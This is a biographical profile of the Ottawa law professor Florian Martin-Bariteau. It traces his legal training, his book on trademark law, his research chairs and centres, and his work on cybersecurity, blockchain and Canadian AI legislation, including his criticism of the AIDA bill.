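# Florian Martin-Bariteau: career in technology law and route into AI policy

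## Legal training and the doctorate on trademark law

Florian Martin-Bariteau is a legal scholar at the University of Ottawa who works on technology law and policy, especially artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and quantum technologies. He holds the University Research Chair in Technology and Society, a fixed-term research post that the university awards to its own professors. He also directs the Centre for Law, Technology and Society, the university's research group on technology law, ethics and policy. He has been a full professor since 1 May 2026. The university's promotion notice, *Florian Martin-Bariteau*, introduces him as "a technologist and creative turned legal scholar". His degrees are all in law, and his technology background comes from jobs and projects.

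### Two legal traditions

Colonists brought two systems of private law to Canada, one from England and one from France. Private law governs contracts, property and injuries between private parties. After the Battle of Quebec in 1759, the English system prevailed everywhere except Quebec, according to the Department of Justice Canada's *Where our legal system comes from*. In the English system, called the common law, many rules exist only in past decisions, which guide later judges who face similar facts. Quebec kept the civil law, which starts from a code, a statute that sets out the rules in general terms. ("Civil" here is unrelated to the split between civil and criminal cases.) A code has to be comprehensive, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Civil Law*, because gaps in it leave judges making the law.

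Common law and civil law overlap in practice. Judges in Ontario look first for a statute on the point, and judges in Quebec turn to earlier decisions once they have read the Code. The two systems differ most when no specific rule fits. A common law judge then reasons from decided cases, while a civil law judge reasons from the Code's general articles.

Law students learn these habits early. In a history of its common law faculty, the University of Ottawa (2022) notes that teachers present the two systems quite differently. Twenty Canadian law schools teach the common law and six teach the civil law. Martin-Bariteau took his first degrees in France and his doctorate in Montréal, both civil law jurisdictions. Since September 2016 he has worked in the Common Law Section of Ottawa's Faculty of Law, which teaches the judge-made tradition used outside Quebec. A separate section teaches Quebec's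 civil law. Ottawa is probably the easiest place in Canada to move from civil law to common law, since it teaches common law in French as well as English. The university lists him among the permanent professors of the French programme.

The legal tradition a lawyer trained in may matter little for much of technology law, because privacy and copyright rest largely on statutes and treaties that lawyers from either the civil or common law tradition can read. It matters more in trademark law, the subject of Martin-Bariteau's doctorate. The federal Trademarks Act applies across Canada but leaves many private law questions open, such as what kind of property a trademark is. Under the federal Interpretation Act, courts fill such gaps with the private law of the province concerned, so one national trademark can rest on common law concepts in one province and civil law concepts in another.

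Unregistered marks show the same split. A trader in Ontario can sue for "passing off", a wrong that judges developed case by case, while a trader in Quebec can rely on the Civil Code's general rule about fault. The relation between the two traditions is contested. *Propriété intellectuelle, Cour suprême du Canada et droit civil* (Rivoire and Gold, 2015) is a whole article on intellectual property, the Supreme Court and the civil law. Someone who writes about Canadian trademarks but has trained in only one tradition will miss part of the subject.

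### Aix-Marseille and Montréal

Martin-Bariteau holds three degrees from the Université d'Aix-Marseille in the south of France, according to his official University of Ottawa biography, *Florian Martin-Bariteau*. They are a licence in law, a maîtrise in business law, and a master's in intellectual property and information technology law. In the French system of the time, the licence was the first degree and normally took three years, and the maîtrise marked the end of a fourth year. The master's is the closest to his later work because it combined intellectual property with computing. He also holds two certificates, one in criminal law, criminology and forensic sciences and the other in legal and moral sciences.

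From 2008 to 2011 he was Vice-President for Student Affairs at Université Paul-Cézanne Aix-Marseille III, one of the three universities that merged in 2012 to form Aix-Marseille University. He was then a teaching assistant and junior lecturer in the Faculty of Law and Politics in 2011–2012.

According to the same biography, he has also worked as a developer, a creative and a publicist, and now uses those skills to spread research findings and deal with the people who use them. It gives no dates or employers for this work. This alone would be weak evidence for the "technologist" label, but there is stronger evidence from his time at the Université de Montréal.

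At Montréal he lectured in the Faculty of Law and the department of computer science. He coordinated the L. R. Wilson Chair in Information Technology and Electronic Commerce Law, a research chair in the law faculty. He also co-founded and coordinated OpenUM, which began as a project of that chair.

OpenUM is a web platform on which researchers at the Université de Montréal build their own sites. It runs on WordPress and supplies ready-made designs for academics and research centres. A professor with no programming knowledge can use it to post publications, announce a conference or list the members of a team. The workshop guide by OpenUM (2025) presents the platform partly as a matter of fairness, because it lets every researcher publicise their work and control their online identity. OpenUM began as a side project of a law chair, and the university's information technology staff and a digital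 research centre now run it.

The underlying software was called ForceRouge. Its manual, *Guide de l'utilisateur* (Martin-Bariteau and Robert, 2015), explains version 0.9.6 field by field. Much of the advice is basic, such as leaving accents and spaces out of file names and not changing a page's address after publication, because search engines would lose track of it. Some of it is closer to a lawyer's concerns. A blog post had separate fields for the original source, for a text reproduced in full from elsewhere, and for the person who had led the author to it, and the manual linked to a published code of good practice on such credits.

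His guide shows that he was close to the daily workings of the software while he was finishing a doctorate in law, but it does not establish who wrote which parts of the code. In 2015 a ForceRouge site could hold articles, publications, conferences, press coverage, courses and a directory of people, and participants in the 2025 workshop switched on the same six modules. Sites beyond the law faculty also used the software. The website of Florence Millerand, a researcher on expertise and collaboration online, credits ForceRouge, OpenUM and the L. R. Wilson Chair in its footer.

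In 2015 he also received two outside appointments, as a Young Scholar of the Jean-Louis Baudouin Chair in Civil Law at Montréal and as a global fellow in internet policy at the Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade (ITS Rio), a research institute in Rio de Janeiro.

The call for applications, ITS Rio's *ITS Global Policy Fellowship Program 2015* (2015), gives a fair idea of what the second involved. Fellows spent four weeks in Brazil, from 29 June to 27 July, with the team that had developed the Marco Civil, the Brazilian law of April 2014 that protects privacy, free expression and net neutrality online. They visited technology companies and the committee that steers the Brazilian internet, and met ministry officials and members of Congress. Each fellow had to give at least one public seminar and publish at least one piece about the stay. Although the programme was short and fellows paid for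 their own travel to Brazil, it is the earliest post in his biography that concerned internet policymaking.

The Université de Montréal awarded him the LL.D. (Doctor of Laws) in December 2016, three months after he joined the University of Ottawa. His LL.D. is an earned research doctorate, equivalent to a PhD in law, though many universities give the degree as an honour. Montréal graded his doctorate "exceptional", which his biography equates with the top 5%, and put him on its honour list.

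### *Le droit de marque*

His first book grew out of his doctorate and appeared within two years of it. It is called *Le droit de marque* ("Trademark Law"), and in the subtitle he describes his approach as functional and its setting as an economy that is now worldwide and digital.

The Trademarks Act, as quoted by the law firm Osler, defines a trademark as a sign or combination of signs that a person uses, or plans to use, to distinguish their goods or services from those of others. The sign can be a name, a logo or the shape of a bottle. The right covers the sign, not the product, so a rival may sell the same kind of running shoe as long as buyers can tell which company it comes from. A brand is the whole reputation that a business builds around its signs. French uses *marque* for both, which may be why *Le droit de marque* spends time distinguishing them. The description from its publisher,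 LexisNexis, lists that distinction among the book's main contents.

A lawyer who takes a functional approach begins with what a mark does in the market and uses the answer to decide how far the law should protect it. Martin-Bariteau gives a chapter to each of four functions:

- Origin: the mark tells buyers which business stands behind a product.
- Quality: buyers who liked the product once can expect the same standard again.
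- Exclusivity: the mark reserves a sign to one owner.
- Advertising: the mark attracts customers by itself, through the associations it has gathered.

The case for protection gets harder to make further down the list. Almost everyone agrees that a seller should not trick buyers about who made a product. The last two functions mainly serve the owner, and they face an old objection. The American legal theorist Felix Cohen pointed out in 1935 that courts protect marks because they are valuable, even though much of that value exists only because courts protect them. If exclusivity is itself a function, the argument risks becoming circular, because the owner gets an exclusive right on the ground that the mark's function is to be exclusive. The objection doesn't apply to the origin function, since a confused buyer suffers a loss whatever the courts do. An advocate of the functional approach therefore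 needs an outside standard for the other two. The public interest is an obvious candidate, and the book examines the functions of a mark from that perspective.

One of the online disputes the book covers involves Jeremy Cooperstock, a professor in Montréal with a grievance against United Airlines. He ran a site called Untied.com, which collected passengers' complaints under a name and design that played on the airline's own. United sued, and in 2017 the Federal Court ruled in its favour on both trademark and copyright.

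If a passenger mistakes such a site for United's own complaints page, the mark has failed to show origin, and the airline has a strong claim. That claim is weaker if the joke is obvious. The quality function is barely relevant, because Cooperstock sold no flights. But a page of angry stories under an altered version of the name damages the name's appeal even when nobody is confused, so a court that protects the advertising function gives the airline a legal means to act against its critics. Passengers have an interest both in knowing whose site they are reading and in being able to read the complaints. The outcome can therefore depend on which functions the law protects, and how strongly.

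Legal systems have answered that question differently, which is one reason the book compares them. According to the publisher, Martin-Bariteau traces the history of trademark law through British and American common law, French civil law and European law. When the University of Ottawa announced the book, it explained this choice of systems by noting that British and American law shaped Canada's in the past and that European Union law increasingly does so now. The European material bears most directly on his method, because the Union's top court explicitly considers what functions a trademark serves. In *L'Oréal v Bellure* (2009), a dispute over cheap perfumes that imitated famous ones, the court held that the law can protect not only a mark's role in showing origin but also its roles in quality, communication, investment and advertising. Canada's statute defines a mark by its ability to distinguish,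 but it also forbids uses likely to depreciate the goodwill attached to a registered mark, which comes close to protecting advertising value.

In the book, he also considers whether a mark is a "chose in action" or a right of property, a question that reflects his background in both civil and common law. A chose in action is a common law category for rights enforceable only by going to court, such as a debt. Civil lawyers do not classify property that way. An author trained only in French law would have little reason to raise the question, while one trained only in Ontario might take the category for granted.

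He proposes a way of interpreting trademark law for the digital economy. The university described the aim as a renewed approach to trademark law that brings out the origin of the rights, the reasons for them, and the conditions for recognising and exercising them. The book's three parts follow that plan, moving from the history of marks and the rights in them, through the four functions, to the scope of trademark law and its working rules. The book is meant to guide people who have to interpret and apply the law in a global and digital market. They need such a guide because a Canadian registration gives rights only in Canada, even though a website can be viewed from other countries.

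Parliament had passed large amendments to the Act in 2014, but they took effect only in June 2019, after the book came out. They let owners register more kinds of sign, such as scents and textures, and removed the requirement to use a mark before registering it. The second change is hard to reconcile with a functional theory, because customers cannot learn anything about origin or quality from a sign they have not yet seen. At that stage, registration can only serve to keep others from using the sign. Artificial intelligence does not appear in the chapter headings, and he published on it later.

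The book's only public competition result is from the 2018 Walter Owen Book Prize, which rewards legal writing and new contributions to Canadian legal scholarship. His biography calls him the runner-up. The Canadian Foundation for Legal Research's *Walter Owen Book Prize winner announced* (2018) more precisely lists his book as one of two finalists besides the winner. Yaëll Emerich of McGill University won the $10,000 prize, from 19 entries, for a comparative study of property law. The other finalist, by Ivan Tchotourian and Naomi Koffi, dealt with hedge funds and corporate governance.

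The competition was also narrower than the biography's phrase "Canada's best legal publications" might suggest, because the prize goes to books in French in even-numbered years and books in English in odd ones. The standard was still demanding for a book that began as a doctoral thesis, since the rules published by the Canadian Bar Association restrict the prize to books of great value to lawyers and judges in their daily duties.

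## Posts at the University of Ottawa and fellowships abroad

Martin-Bariteau joined the University of Ottawa's Common Law Section in September 2016. When *Le droit de marque* came out, he was an assistant professor, the usual first rank for a Canadian academic on the way to tenure (a permanent post). The university gave him tenure and promoted him to associate professor on 1 May 2020. Three colleagues received tenure and the same promotion that day, according to the university's *Seven Common Law professors granted tenure and promotion*. He became a full professor on 1 May 2026.

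His research subjects changed more than his academic rank did. Shortly before he received tenure, the University of Ottawa's *Wolfgang Alschner and Florian Martin-Bariteau* described his field as technology and intellectual property law, with a special interest in blockchain (a shared record kept by many computers so that no single owner controls it), AI, cybersecurity, secrets and whistleblowers. In its 2026 promotion notice, the university lists AI, cybersecurity and quantum technologies, but not intellectual property.

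### Two terms as research chair

A University Research Chair gives a professor research money on top of an ordinary post. The chairs go to people with a strong record or exceptional promise, and the money supplements outside grants, according to the University of Ottawa's *University Research Chairs*. The university's *Launch of URC Competition* (2024) sets the term at five years, renewable once. Martin-Bariteau's first term began on 1 July 2020, two months after tenure, and the university announced his renewal on 29 September 2025. On the standard terms, he should hold the chair until about 2030, with no further renewal.

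Before renewing a chair, the University of Ottawa consults external evaluators and weighs the holder's output, international recognition, record with students and the quality of the next research plan. This review makes the renewal better evidence of his standing than the faculty's statement that the chair had left "a lasting impact on scholarship". The University of Ottawa's *At the frontiers of technology and society* gives no measure of that impact.

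The plan for the first term covered the security, regulation and governance of AI, blockchain and quantum technologies. Its main theme was the emergence of "algorithmic law". The University of Ottawa's *Florian Martin-Bariteau Awarded University Research Chair on Technology and Society* describes this as the study of how automated systems are used to make decisions, govern and regulate, and how they affect democratic freedoms and access to justice. For example, if a benefits office uses software to decide who qualifies for a payment, the software applies the legal rule, and a claimant contesting a refusal has to find out how it reached the result.

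The University of Ottawa describes two themes for the second term, the governance of algorithmic platforms and the governance of society in the quantum era. Algorithmic platforms are services such as social networks and online marketplaces, where software decides what each person sees. The plan stresses inequalities of power and information. For example, a platform company knows how its ranking works and what its users do, while users and regulators mostly see the results.

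Blockchain is no longer a main theme and appears as earlier work to build on. AI no longer has its own heading either, though much of it presumably falls under platforms. Quantum technology, previously third in a list, now makes up half of the programme. His focus also seems to have shifted from public to private power. "Algorithmic law" referred mainly to courts and public offices that automate their decisions, while platforms are mostly private companies. But the university describes both plans in a few sentences, and the plans overlap a good deal.

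Under the renewed plan, helping new technology along takes priority over holding it back because of what might go wrong, as long as the results are inclusive and responsible. Whether that is wise depends on the risk. A large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption protecting messages and bank records, and someone who copies encrypted files today could read them once such a machine exists, so waiting for proof of harm would be a poor policy. Lawmakers could act on this potential risk without holding back quantum research by requiring companies to replace vulnerable encryption early.

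### The Centre for Law, Technology and Society

The Centre dates from 2009, although the university's work on technology law is older. In 2020 the university counted more than 100 researchers and students there, including undergraduates. In June 2026 it listed 29 faculty members, 20 of whom teach law. The others work in fields such as communication, criminology, philosophy and engineering. Eight of the 29 hold federally funded Canada Research Chairs. Another 16 people are associate members, who mostly work elsewhere, including in Cape Town and Cairo.

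Its members study subjects including privacy, intellectual property, digital media, online safety and traditional knowledge. The Centre supports the law faculty's teaching in technology law, including an option within the basic law degree and graduate programmes in English and French. Some members take cases to court. Marina Pavlović, for example, was lead counsel for the Centre's public interest clinic when it intervened before the Supreme Court of Canada in *Uber v Heller*, a dispute over the contract terms Uber imposed on its drivers.

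Martin-Bariteau became director of the Centre within about sixteen months of arriving, as he held the post by 4 January 2018, when the University of Ottawa (2018) reported the appointment of new members. The university's vice-president for research appoints the director, who represents the Centre and is responsible for its staff, administration and activities. A management committee of professors, including Martin-Bariteau, protects the Centre's independence and approved the new members in 2018.

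The university renewed his mandate on 1 September 2021. He went on academic leave on 1 July 2022, at the start of his Harvard year, and Pavlović and the criminologist Valerie Steeves ran the Centre as interim co-directors. The University of Ottawa's *Marina Pavlović and Valerie Steeves appointed Interim Directors* gave 1 July 2023 as his expected return date, and he is director today.

In its promotion notice, the university credits him with expanding the Centre's reach and calls the Centre "Canada's premier research hub" in its field, though it is judging its own centre. The membership is large, but it is hard to say how much of that is due to him, since some of the best-known members, such as the internet law scholar Michael Geist, were already well known before he arrived.

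### The AI + Society Initiative

His first large role focused on AI came through the Centre. On 28 January 2020 the university announced the AI + Society Initiative, a research programme on the social effects and governance of AI, led by Martin-Bariteau. Scotiabank, one of Canada's largest banks, gave $750,000, which the Ottawa Business Journal reported would go to two projects, one on designing ethical and inclusive AI systems and the other on regulation around the world and what it means for Canadian policymakers. A bank has a stake in how governments regulate AI, though there is no sign that Scotiabank steered the findings.

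In the summer of 2020 a second funder, the university's Alex Trebek Forum for Dialogue, paid for work on health and the environment. This led to the four streams the university describes: inclusion, regulation, health and environment. Both funders have fellowships named after them for students and doctoral researchers.

Other people do much of the Initiative's work. Karine Gentelet, a professor at the Université du Québec en Outaouais, and students at Ottawa compiled a reference directory on digital and AI ethics for First Nations with the Initiative's support. In October 2025 the University of Ottawa announced a white paper on a Canadian approach to AI, led by Kelly Bronson and Anne Pasek. Martin-Bariteau's most visible contribution is a series of policy briefs for governments.

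He probably still directs the Initiative, but the recent evidence is indirect. The University of Ottawa listed him as director in July 2025, and the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's research centre on the internet and society, still did so in April 2026. The Initiative is active. *Governing with AI* (2026), from IVADO, an AI research consortium based at the Université de Montréal, announced a joint brief in March. In August the University of Ottawa listed a single contact address for the Initiative and his research chair, without naming a director. His September 2026 profile doesn't mention the role. He may have stepped down, or someone may just have shortened the text.

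### Harvard and three French universities

Martin-Bariteau was one of eight fellows the Berkman Klein Center chose for the academic year 2022–2023. He went there to study how the law should protect whistleblowers and the security researchers who look for dangerous flaws in the public interest. The University of Ottawa described this as work on human-centric cybersecurity frameworks for responsible AI.

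Protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers is relevant to AI because outsiders rarely know how a company's system behaves or what its managers have learned about it. Employees may know from internal documents, and researchers can sometimes find out by testing the product. But an employee who speaks up can lose a job or face a lawsuit, and a researcher who tests without permission may break the law. If these risks silence them, a company can call its AI responsible and nobody can check. The university's examples of whistleblowers were Edward Snowden, who exposed mass surveillance by American intelligence, and Christopher Wylie, Frances Haugen and Sophie Zhang, who revealed practices at or around Facebook.

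Deciding which disclosures deserve protection is much harder. A researcher who reports a flaw privately gives the company time to repair it, while one who publishes a working attack at once also helps criminals. But a company that receives only private reports can ignore them. The university said in its announcement that "certain hacktivism", meaning hacking for a political cause, is essential to digital security, but the word "certain" doesn't specify which kinds.

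His publications and events that year covered a wider range of topics than this plan. The Berkman Klein Center lists a November 2022 report for the Council of Europe on blockchains, human rights and democracy, and a commentary on AI regulation. In April 2023 the center and the AI + Society Initiative held a discussion of copyright and AI training. He remains a Faculty Associate of the center alongside his job in Ottawa.

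He has also returned to France three times as a visiting professor. In 2023 he was at Université Jean-Monnet in Saint-Étienne, in the law faculty and its research centre, CERCRID. In 2024 he visited Université Côte d'Azur's interdisciplinary AI institute and QuantAlps, the quantum institute in Grenoble. The University of Ottawa gives only the years, so the visits may have been short. The hosts fit the direction of his research, and he visited QuantAlps the year before quantum technology became half of his chair's programme.

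### *The Security of Self*

Martin-Bariteau also edited a book on cybersecurity with Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary. It was published in November 2025, is free to read, and has eleven chapters by 21 contributors. Its theme is close to that of the Harvard fellowship, but the editors trace the book to conversations among Canadian policy specialists and a workshop at Concordia University in June 2023. They thank their research chairs and a cybersecurity partnership for funding, and do not mention Harvard.

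Specialists usually define cybersecurity as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data, meaning that only the right people can read it, nobody tampers with it, and it is there when someone needs it. Laidlaw and Martin-Bariteau (2025) argue in *The Security of Self* that this definition serves states and companies first. National security officials worry about infrastructure, and companies worry about cost and reputation. Both see people as threats, victims or careless employees who click on the wrong link. The editors want the main purpose of cybersecurity to be protecting people from harm and strengthening their rights. Governments would still protect networks and organisations, but they would do so because people depend on them.

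The book's first case is Amazon's Ring doorbell camera. A violent partner who controls the account can use the camera to watch the person it is supposed to protect. This may not be a security failure by the usual definition, because no stranger has broken in, the data is intact, and the system is working as designed. An engineer who started from the safety of everyone in the home would have to plan for that partner from the beginning.

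The editors divide their approach into three tasks: protecting people against threats to their security and human rights, understanding how people behave and who is vulnerable, and enabling people to exercise their rights. They apply it to the sexual blackmail of teenagers, social media feeds that promote self-harm, spyware on journalists' phones, and disinformation. Two chapters in particular deal with AI. Sébastien Gambs examines technical ways for people to find out whether a model was trained on their data and to have that data removed. Fenwick McKelvey and colleagues argue that affected communities should take part in assessing government AI systems.

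The range is also the main weakness. If harassment, addictive design and false news are all cybersecurity problems, the word no longer helps a minister decide what to fund first. Stopping a network intrusion also takes different skills from helping a frightened teenager. The editors answer in part that they are not offering another definition, since more than four hundred already exist, but want the political attention that the word "cybersecurity" brings. That is a fair tactical argument, though the word could also bring in the security agencies whose priorities they criticise.

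A sharper disagreement in the book concerns human rights, on which the editors ground their approach. Jonathon Penney, who writes on disinformation, accepts that people should come first but advises governments not to base the policy on rights, because competing rights claims lead to deadlock. According to the chapter summary in the University of Ottawa's *The Security of Self*, he expects more from consumer protection or a legal duty of care, which would oblige companies to take reasonable steps against harm. The two views are compatible if rights are the reason for a law and a duty of care is the rule it applies. But the choice matters in practice, because a platform can defend almost any post as free expression and would find careless design harder to defend.

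Adam Molnar's chapter comes closest to the Harvard project. He examines the legal position of university researchers who use ordinary security testing methods, and finds serious uncertainty under criminal law, copyright, contract and negligence. He asks governments for stronger legal safeguards. The editors call their book a manifesto, which is accurate for the introduction, since it argues for changing priorities and does not test whether the change would reduce harm.

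### Research partnerships

The Human-Centric Cybersecurity Partnership, a network of academic, government and industry partners, helped pay for the book. Martin-Bariteau leads its stream on transparency and accountability. He has also led the work on a roadmap for the digital transformation of the justice system in Autonomy through Cyberjustice Technologies, a Montréal-based project on using technology to improve access to justice. He is a co-investigator and group leader in the Global Journalism Innovation Lab. All three receive money from the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council, Canada's federal funder for those fields.

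His quantum work has its own partnership, QuORUM, a consortium of researchers in Quebec and Ontario who study quantum protocols. The federal Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council funds the consortium, which is an unusual source of funding for a law professor. He is also a co-investigator of Open AIR, a network that studies innovation in Africa.

He previously sat on the board of SERENE-RISC, a national cybersecurity network, and co-led Connected Canada, a project on what citizenship means when public life moves online, with the communication scholar Elizabeth Dubois. The project set out a research agenda on how Canadians use the internet. In 2020, he and Dubois edited a book in the same field, *Citizenship in a Connected Canada*.

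### Honours

His own university gave him his first awards after the doctorate. He received the Common Law Section's prize for emerging researchers for 2018–2019 and an early-career research award for the humanities and social sciences in 2024.

The Royal Society of Canada, the national academy of scholars and artists, honoured him twice in 2025. One honour was election to its College of New Scholars, Artists and Scientists, which is open to people with exceptional accomplishments who are within fifteen years of their doctorate. The University of Ottawa attributed his election to his early legal work on blockchains, his research partnerships, his books and his advice to governments. The university has called him a "thought leader" since at least 2020.

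He then won the Society's Kitty Newman Memorial Award, for an emerging scholar in philosophy, which the award defines broadly to include law and ethics (University of Ottawa, 2025). The Royal Society of Canada's *2025 Award Winners* (2025) describes him as one of the country's leading experts on the legal and ethical issues of technology. It cites initiatives he has set up that prepare Canadians for the technological challenges of this century, and does not mention any particular book or theory.

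## From technology law to Canadian AI legislation

Martin-Bariteau first testified before Parliament less than six months after he joined the University of Ottawa. The House of Commons of Canada's *Minutes of Proceedings* (2017) date the hearing to 23 February 2017 and already list him as director of the Centre. A committee of MPs was reviewing the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), the federal privacy law on how businesses handle personal information. His Ottawa colleague Teresa Scassa, a specialist in information law who later edited a book on AI with him, also testified that day.

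In his opening statement, which openparliament.ca reproduces, he told the MPs that he would focus on enforcement powers and reputation, then discuss the scope of the Act. Enforcement was a well-known weakness of PIPEDA because the Privacy Commissioner could investigate a complaint and recommend a remedy, but could not fine a company or order it to change its practices. Six years later, his main criticism of Canada's AI bill also concerned enforcement.

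### Whistleblowers and blockchain

His work on whistleblowers began well before the Harvard fellowship. While still an assistant professor, he wrote *Whistleblowing in Canada* with Véronique Newman, a law student, using a federal grant for reviewing existing research. They set out to explain the legal framework but also came to stress its gaps. According to the University of Ottawa, they argued that people who don't know the criteria for protection, or the risks they run, will not come forward.

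Blockchain was his other early subject. He founded a project called the Blockchain Legal Lab, and in 2020 he and Marco Pontello published an overview of smart contracts in Canadian law. A smart contract is a program, usually on a blockchain, that carries out a transaction once certain conditions are met. A lender could use one to disable a borrower's car when a payment is late. The lender wouldn't have to go to court, but the program couldn't take into account the reason for the late payment, such as an error by the bank.

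His longest freely available work on the subject is *The Impact of Blockchains* (G'sell and Martin-Bariteau, 2022), a report for the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation of 46 European states. In it, he and Florence G'sell, a professor of private law in France, ask whether people who deal with one another on blockchain platforms gain or lose fundamental rights.

Much of their answer depends on how hard it is to change a blockchain. Each block of data contains a fingerprint of the block before it, so altering an old entry breaks the match with every later block, and the other computers on the network reject the change. This is useful where people distrust officials, because a corrupt land registrar can't secretly change who owns a plot. But it also makes it harder to comply with data protection laws, which often give people a right to have their data corrected or erased. The report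 suggests keeping personal data off the chain, or encrypting it and destroying the key when someone asks for deletion. The second option works only as long as nobody can break the encryption.

G'sell and Martin-Bariteau reject the belief, held by some enthusiasts, that code could replace law altogether, since people write the code and other people have to live with its errors. Their best example is The DAO, an investment fund whose rules were written into a smart contract. In June 2016 someone exploited a flaw in it and took nearly US$55 million. According to the fund's documentation, the code contained the terms, so the attacker could argue that the terms allowed the transfer. Users of Ethereum, the blockchain on which the fund ran, then voted to rewrite its history and cancel the transfer, although the technology was meant to make this impossible. The investors recovered their money through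 that vote, without any court deciding what they were owed.

The report's discussion of elections is less careful. Its closing table matches blockchain's opportunities and risks with the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights, but lists only opportunities under free elections. A blockchain can protect a ballot after it is recorded, but it can't detect whether malware changed the vote on the voter's phone or whether a relative stood over the voter.

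AI is only a small part of the report. The two professors expect it to make smart contracts more flexible by letting them apply conditions too vague for ordinary code, such as those using the term "reasonable". The parties would then find it harder to predict what the program will do. The professors also cite the Council's work on AI as a model for a similar initiative on blockchain.

### *Artificial Intelligence and the Law in Canada*

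By then he had published a book on AI with Scassa, *Artificial Intelligence and the Law in Canada* (2021). It covers how existing Canadian law might apply to AI, where that law has gaps, and what reform should address. Canada had little litigation or legislation specific to AI at the time, so the contributors mostly had to work from law made for other purposes.

The book has sixteen chapters. Eleven each cover an area of law or a legal problem, such as copyright, negligence or health; three cover the use of AI by lawyers and judges; and two cover other countries. According to Katarina Daniels (2021), a law librarian at McGill University writing in *CLLR 46.4*, an issue of the Canadian Law Library Review, the chapters follow nearly the same template. A chapter opens with an overview and a list of key challenges, and closes with risks and opportunities, gaps in the law, and further reading.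 Daniels thought the lists of gaps would be useful to policymakers, but noted that criminal law, employment law and evidence have no chapters of their own. Employment is a surprising omission, given how early companies began using software to sort job applicants.

The editors decline to define AI strictly. In a passage that Daniels quotes, they argue that "the rule of law is better served by governing behaviours and actions" than by governing particular technologies. There is a good case for this, since a ban on hiring discrimination applies to both a prejudiced manager and a biased program, and it doesn't go out of date when the software changes. But the ban mostly helps after someone has been refused a job and can show why. If legislators want companies to test their systems before selling them, they still have to define the technology that must be tested.

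Martin-Bariteau wrote the chapter *AI and Contract Law* (2021) with Marina Pavlović, his colleague at the Centre. The Cyberjustice project's web page for the chapter has the wrong abstract. It describes legal analytics, the use of data science to search contracts and predict judgments, which is the subject of Wolfgang Alschner's chapter in the same book.

The Council of Europe report cites the contract chapter twice and covers related questions. G'sell and Martin-Bariteau don't think automation overturns contract law, because a contract needs an offer and an acceptance, and a computer can deliver both. Most countries already accept that a person can make a contract through an electronic agent, much as a company makes one through an employee. They are more worried about consent. In most smart contracts, a business offers everyone the same standard terms, and a customer who can't read code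 doesn't know what they are. They therefore want businesses to explain the terms in everyday language beforehand. They add that a court can't make a blockchain undo a transaction but can still order one party to compensate the other.

### What AIDA would have done

In June 2022 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, introduced Bill C-27. Much of it was meant to replace the privacy rules that Martin-Bariteau had discussed with MPs in 2017. It also contained the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), Canada's first attempt at a general law on AI.

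AIDA would have applied to businesses that built, supplied or managed the operation of AI systems in trade between provinces or countries. It excluded federal government institutions, so it largely left out the automated public decisions that were central to Martin-Bariteau's first research chair programme. In *Regulating AI in Canada*, Scassa divides AIDA's obligations into those on anonymised data used in AI, on AI systems in general, and on "high-impact" systems.

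The last group mattered most. A company selling software to rank job applicants across Canada, for example, would have had to determine whether the software was high-impact. If it was, the company would have had to identify and reduce risks of harm or biased results, check that its measures worked, and publish a plain description of the system. It would also have had to tell the minister if the system caused, or was likely to cause, material harm. Breaking these rules could have cost the company up to $10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater, and the bill set higher maximums for the worst conduct.

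But the bill didn't define "high-impact." It left that to later regulations, along with much of what the duties required in practice, so the company couldn't tell from the bill whether the main part applied to it. The definition of harm was also narrow, covering injury and loss to individuals. The Dais, a policy institute at Toronto Metropolitan University, objected in its *Submission on the Proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* that this excluded harm to communities.

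The Minister of Industry would have enforced the Act, with powers to demand records, order an audit and stop the use of a dangerous system. The minister could have delegated this work to an AI and Data Commissioner, an official in the minister's own department. As Scassa points out, the same minister was responsible for helping the Canadian AI industry grow.

### His objections

On 15 August 2022, two months after the bill was introduced, Martin-Bariteau joined Michael Geist to explain it in a 38-minute interview on the Law Bytes podcast (*Episode 139*). Geist said in his introduction that critics thought regulation was overdue but worried about how much of the substance the government had left for later.

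His own criticism is clearest in *AI Regulation Should Not Be a Blank Cheque for Government* (Lévesque and Martin-Bariteau, 2023), an April 2023 article for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. He wrote it with Maroussia Lévesque, who researches AI governance at Harvard Law School. They argue that the bill achieves neither of its two aims, promoting a responsible AI industry and protecting people from harmful systems. Its key terms are undefined and only hint at what companies would have to do. The government would define them through regulations, with limited democratic oversight, and until then nobody could be certain of their rights or duties.

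Lévesque and Martin-Bariteau argue that a vague law is less dangerous when an independent body applies it, and that a minister with a conflict of interest can do less damage when Parliament has written the rules in detail. AIDA had neither safeguard. The government would write the "playbook", and then, they write, "the minister will be the de facto judge, jury and executioner." They argue that companies need a regulator that doesn't change course with each government, and that citizens need one with enough money, independence and expertise to stand up to companies.

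The phrase about the judge and jury is somewhat exaggerated. The whole cabinet would have made the most important regulations, and a court would have tried any company accused of an offence. Canadian governments also usually publish draft regulations for comment, and a parliamentary committee reviews the final ones, though mainly for legality. The underlying criticism still holds, because MPs would have voted on a law without knowing which systems it covered, and a minister who had reasons to be lenient with the industry would still have made the day-to-day decisions about whom to investigate and what to order.

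Many others made the same objection. Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer, was a persistent critic himself. In *Government proposals to amend AIDA*, Sookman (2023) names Scassa and Geist among the bill's critics, along with the signatories of an open letter to the minister and several witnesses before the industry committee. Martin-Bariteau and Lévesque raised the problem fairly early, though, and in terms that a business reader would care about.

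He returned to the subject on 17 July 2023 in The Hill Times, a newspaper that covers Parliament. He wrote that the development and deployment of AI seriously lack transparency, oversight and accountability.

### The government's answer

Four days earlier, the same newspaper had published a defence from the government side, *The ground rules for the industrial adoption of AI*, by Liberal MP Andy Fillmore (2023). It presented the government as coordinating its programmes and policies so that companies develop AI safely and responsibly in Canada.

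The industry department defended the bill more fully in a companion document published in March 2023. There it explained how it expected to use the regulations, including the factors that would make a system high-impact, and promised to consult before any rules took effect. *The AIDA companion document*, a guide on the website of the privacy lawyer Éloïse Gratton, called the department's document particularly helpful because the bill left so many core concepts open. But the document was not legally binding, so a later minister could have ignored it.

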